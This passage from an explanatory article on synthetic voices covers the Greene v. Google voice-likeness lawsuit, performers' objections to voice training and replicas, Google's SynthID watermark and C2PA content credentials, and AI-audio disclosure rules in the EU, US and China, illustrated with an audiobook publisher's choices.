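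Google's answer, if true, would settle whose recordings it used. It wouldn't fully answer a claim like Midler's, because Young & Rubicam had also paid a professional. The court would still have to determine whether anybody asked the actor to sound like Greene or chose him because he did, and whether a radio presenter's voice is distinctive and famous enough to protect.

So far, the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. In its notice moving the case to federal court, Google (2026) cited Greene's allegation that it had copied his recordings. It argued that his claims were really about copyright, which would let federal law override them. Law360 lists *Greene v. Google LLC et al* (2026) as a copyright suit.

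Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in July and sent the case back to state court. *Google suffers another legal setback* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that he held the claims concern the likeness of the generated voice, not the recordings used to make it. BSF, the law firm representing Greene, calls the ruling an early victory. The ruling lets Greene's claims proceed but doesn't decide whether Google imitated him.

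According to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、自然な音声生成AIモデル「Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS/Flash-Lite TTS」発表* (2026), NotebookLM is now called Gemini Notebook and can use Flash TTS. Greene sued eight months before that model came out, so his complaint concerns an older voice.

If California's courts accept Breyer's reading, a designed voice could lead to a lawsuit even when every training recording was properly licensed. The outcome would depend on whom the voice sounds like and why. The publisher's records could help its defense. A description that mentions only age, accent and hoarseness is evidence that the producer wasn't imitating anyone, as OpenAI's casting call was in its case, while an email saying "make her more like Judi Dench" would be evidence of imitation.

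Before publication, the producer could also ask the Glasgow listeners whether Margaret reminds them of anyone. If several name the same actress, choosing another voice is easier than arguing about the resemblance later.

### Performers' objections

Google's consent check protects Moira when somebody wants to copy her voice, but it doesn't protect the people whose recordings were used to train the model on a Glasgow accent. Many performers object that companies trained speech models on their work without asking or paying them. Google hasn't said whose recordings it used for Gemini 3.8.

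The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for research or test scripts. They later concluded that the clients worked for Lovo, a speech company, and that it was selling clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their contract claim and their claims under the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws continue, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims.

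Developers can reply that a model trained on many speakers learns general patterns, much as an actor learns an accent by listening to people, and that no single contributor is audible in the result. This argument is more convincing for common kinds of voice than for rare ones. If the training data included only a handful of hoarse Glaswegian women, each of them contributed a lot to Margaret. Companies can also answer the objection by licensing the recordings they use, as Google says it did with the NotebookLM host.

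Lost work is a separate complaint, and paying for training data doesn't resolve it. If a narrator charges $250 for each finished hour, Margaret's nine hours would cost $2,250, or about 300 times the $7.29 that Gemini costs until the end of December. Checking and editing the synthetic version adds to its cost, but probably not by enough to save the narrator's job.

A voice replica can still be disputed when there is consent. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a talking Darth Vader with an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, which his family had approved. Gemini generated the replies and ElevenLabs' software converted them to speech. The American performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a labour complaint alleging that the company behind the game had replaced its members' work without first bargaining over it.

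The usual reply is that cheap narration creates recordings that would never otherwise exist. A novel expected to sell 200 audio copies won't earn enough to cover a $2,250 narration fee, so no narrator loses work when Gemini reads it. This is a good argument for obscure books and for people who can't read print, but a poor one for a bestseller whose publisher has always hired an actor. Performers can also earn some income from copies of their voices. ElevenLabs pays people who put a copy of their voice in its library when customers use it, and SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with AI companies that let members license theirs.

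Voice design offers performers no such income, because there is no identifiable person to pay. Consent rules for replicas don't cover it either. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract addresses this by requiring producers to notify the union and bargain before replacing a human with a "synthetic performer" that resembles no identifiable actor. That requirement doesn't apply to a small publisher that has never signed a union contract.

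### SynthID and C2PA

According to Constantin, every clip from Google's Gemini Audio models carries a SynthID watermark, and clips in replicated voices also carry C2PA content credentials.

SynthID is a watermark that Google hides in the sound itself, where people can't hear it but a detector can find it. When Google introduced the audio version in 2023, it said the system converted the sound wave into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, added the watermark to the spectrogram, and converted the result back into sound. Google designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed.

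A positive result is good evidence that a SynthID system generated at least part of the audio. It doesn't show that the words are false, that the voice belongs to a real person or that anyone broke a rule. A negative result shows even less, because the clip could come from another company's model or have lost its watermark through heavy editing.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a group of companies that publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. A content credential is a signed statement, usually stored inside the file, that can list the software that made the file and any later edits. It includes a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. If somebody changes the audio, it no longer matches the hash, and software that checks credentials will report the mismatch.

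Credentials hold more information than a watermark but are easier to lose. Raw audio contains only samples, so it has no place to store a credential. If the producer requests Moira's voice as raw audio and joins the pieces, as in the earlier program for the audiobook, the finished file won't contain Google's credential unless a later step adds one. The SynthID watermark should survive because it is in the samples.

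Neither mark measures how closely a voice resembles a real person's. A designed voice tuned to sound like Johansson without her consent would still carry a valid watermark correctly identifying it as synthetic. It would also carry fewer marks than the copy of Moira's voice, which she agreed to.

### Disclosure rules now in force

An ordinary listener learns nothing from a hidden watermark, and some laws require more than a watermark. The rules differ on whether it matters that the voice belongs to a real person.

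Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply audio-generating systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This duty falls on Google rather than the publisher. Suppliers of systems that talk with people, such as phone agents, must also design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

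Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic. A copy of Moira's voice could meet this definition. Margaret's voice probably doesn't, unless it sounds like a real person. The disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil an obviously fictional or artistic work, so a line in the audiobook's credits may do.

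American rules depend more on how people use the voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated phone calls. A company generally needs a person's consent before calling them with an AI voice, and the message must identify the caller at the start. These requirements apply to both designed and replicated voices.

California has required large AI providers to include hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio since August 2026. New York's law on "synthetic performers", in force since June, covers AI performers who aren't recognisable as any real person, but it applies only to performances that people can see and exempts audio advertisements. Under that law, the high-energy DJ from Melbourne could read a radio advert without a disclosure, but the same advert with a synthetic face on screen would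 need one.

Since September 2025, China has generally required AI-generated audio to carry a label that people can hear, such as a spoken notice or a recognisable sound, and another in the file's metadata. The rules make no exception for voices that don't belong to a real person.

Where no law applies, the publisher can still tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. "Narrated by a synthetic voice" would be accurate for both Margaret and Moira. If Moira wants people to know, the credits should also say that she is a real woman who agreed to have her voice copied.
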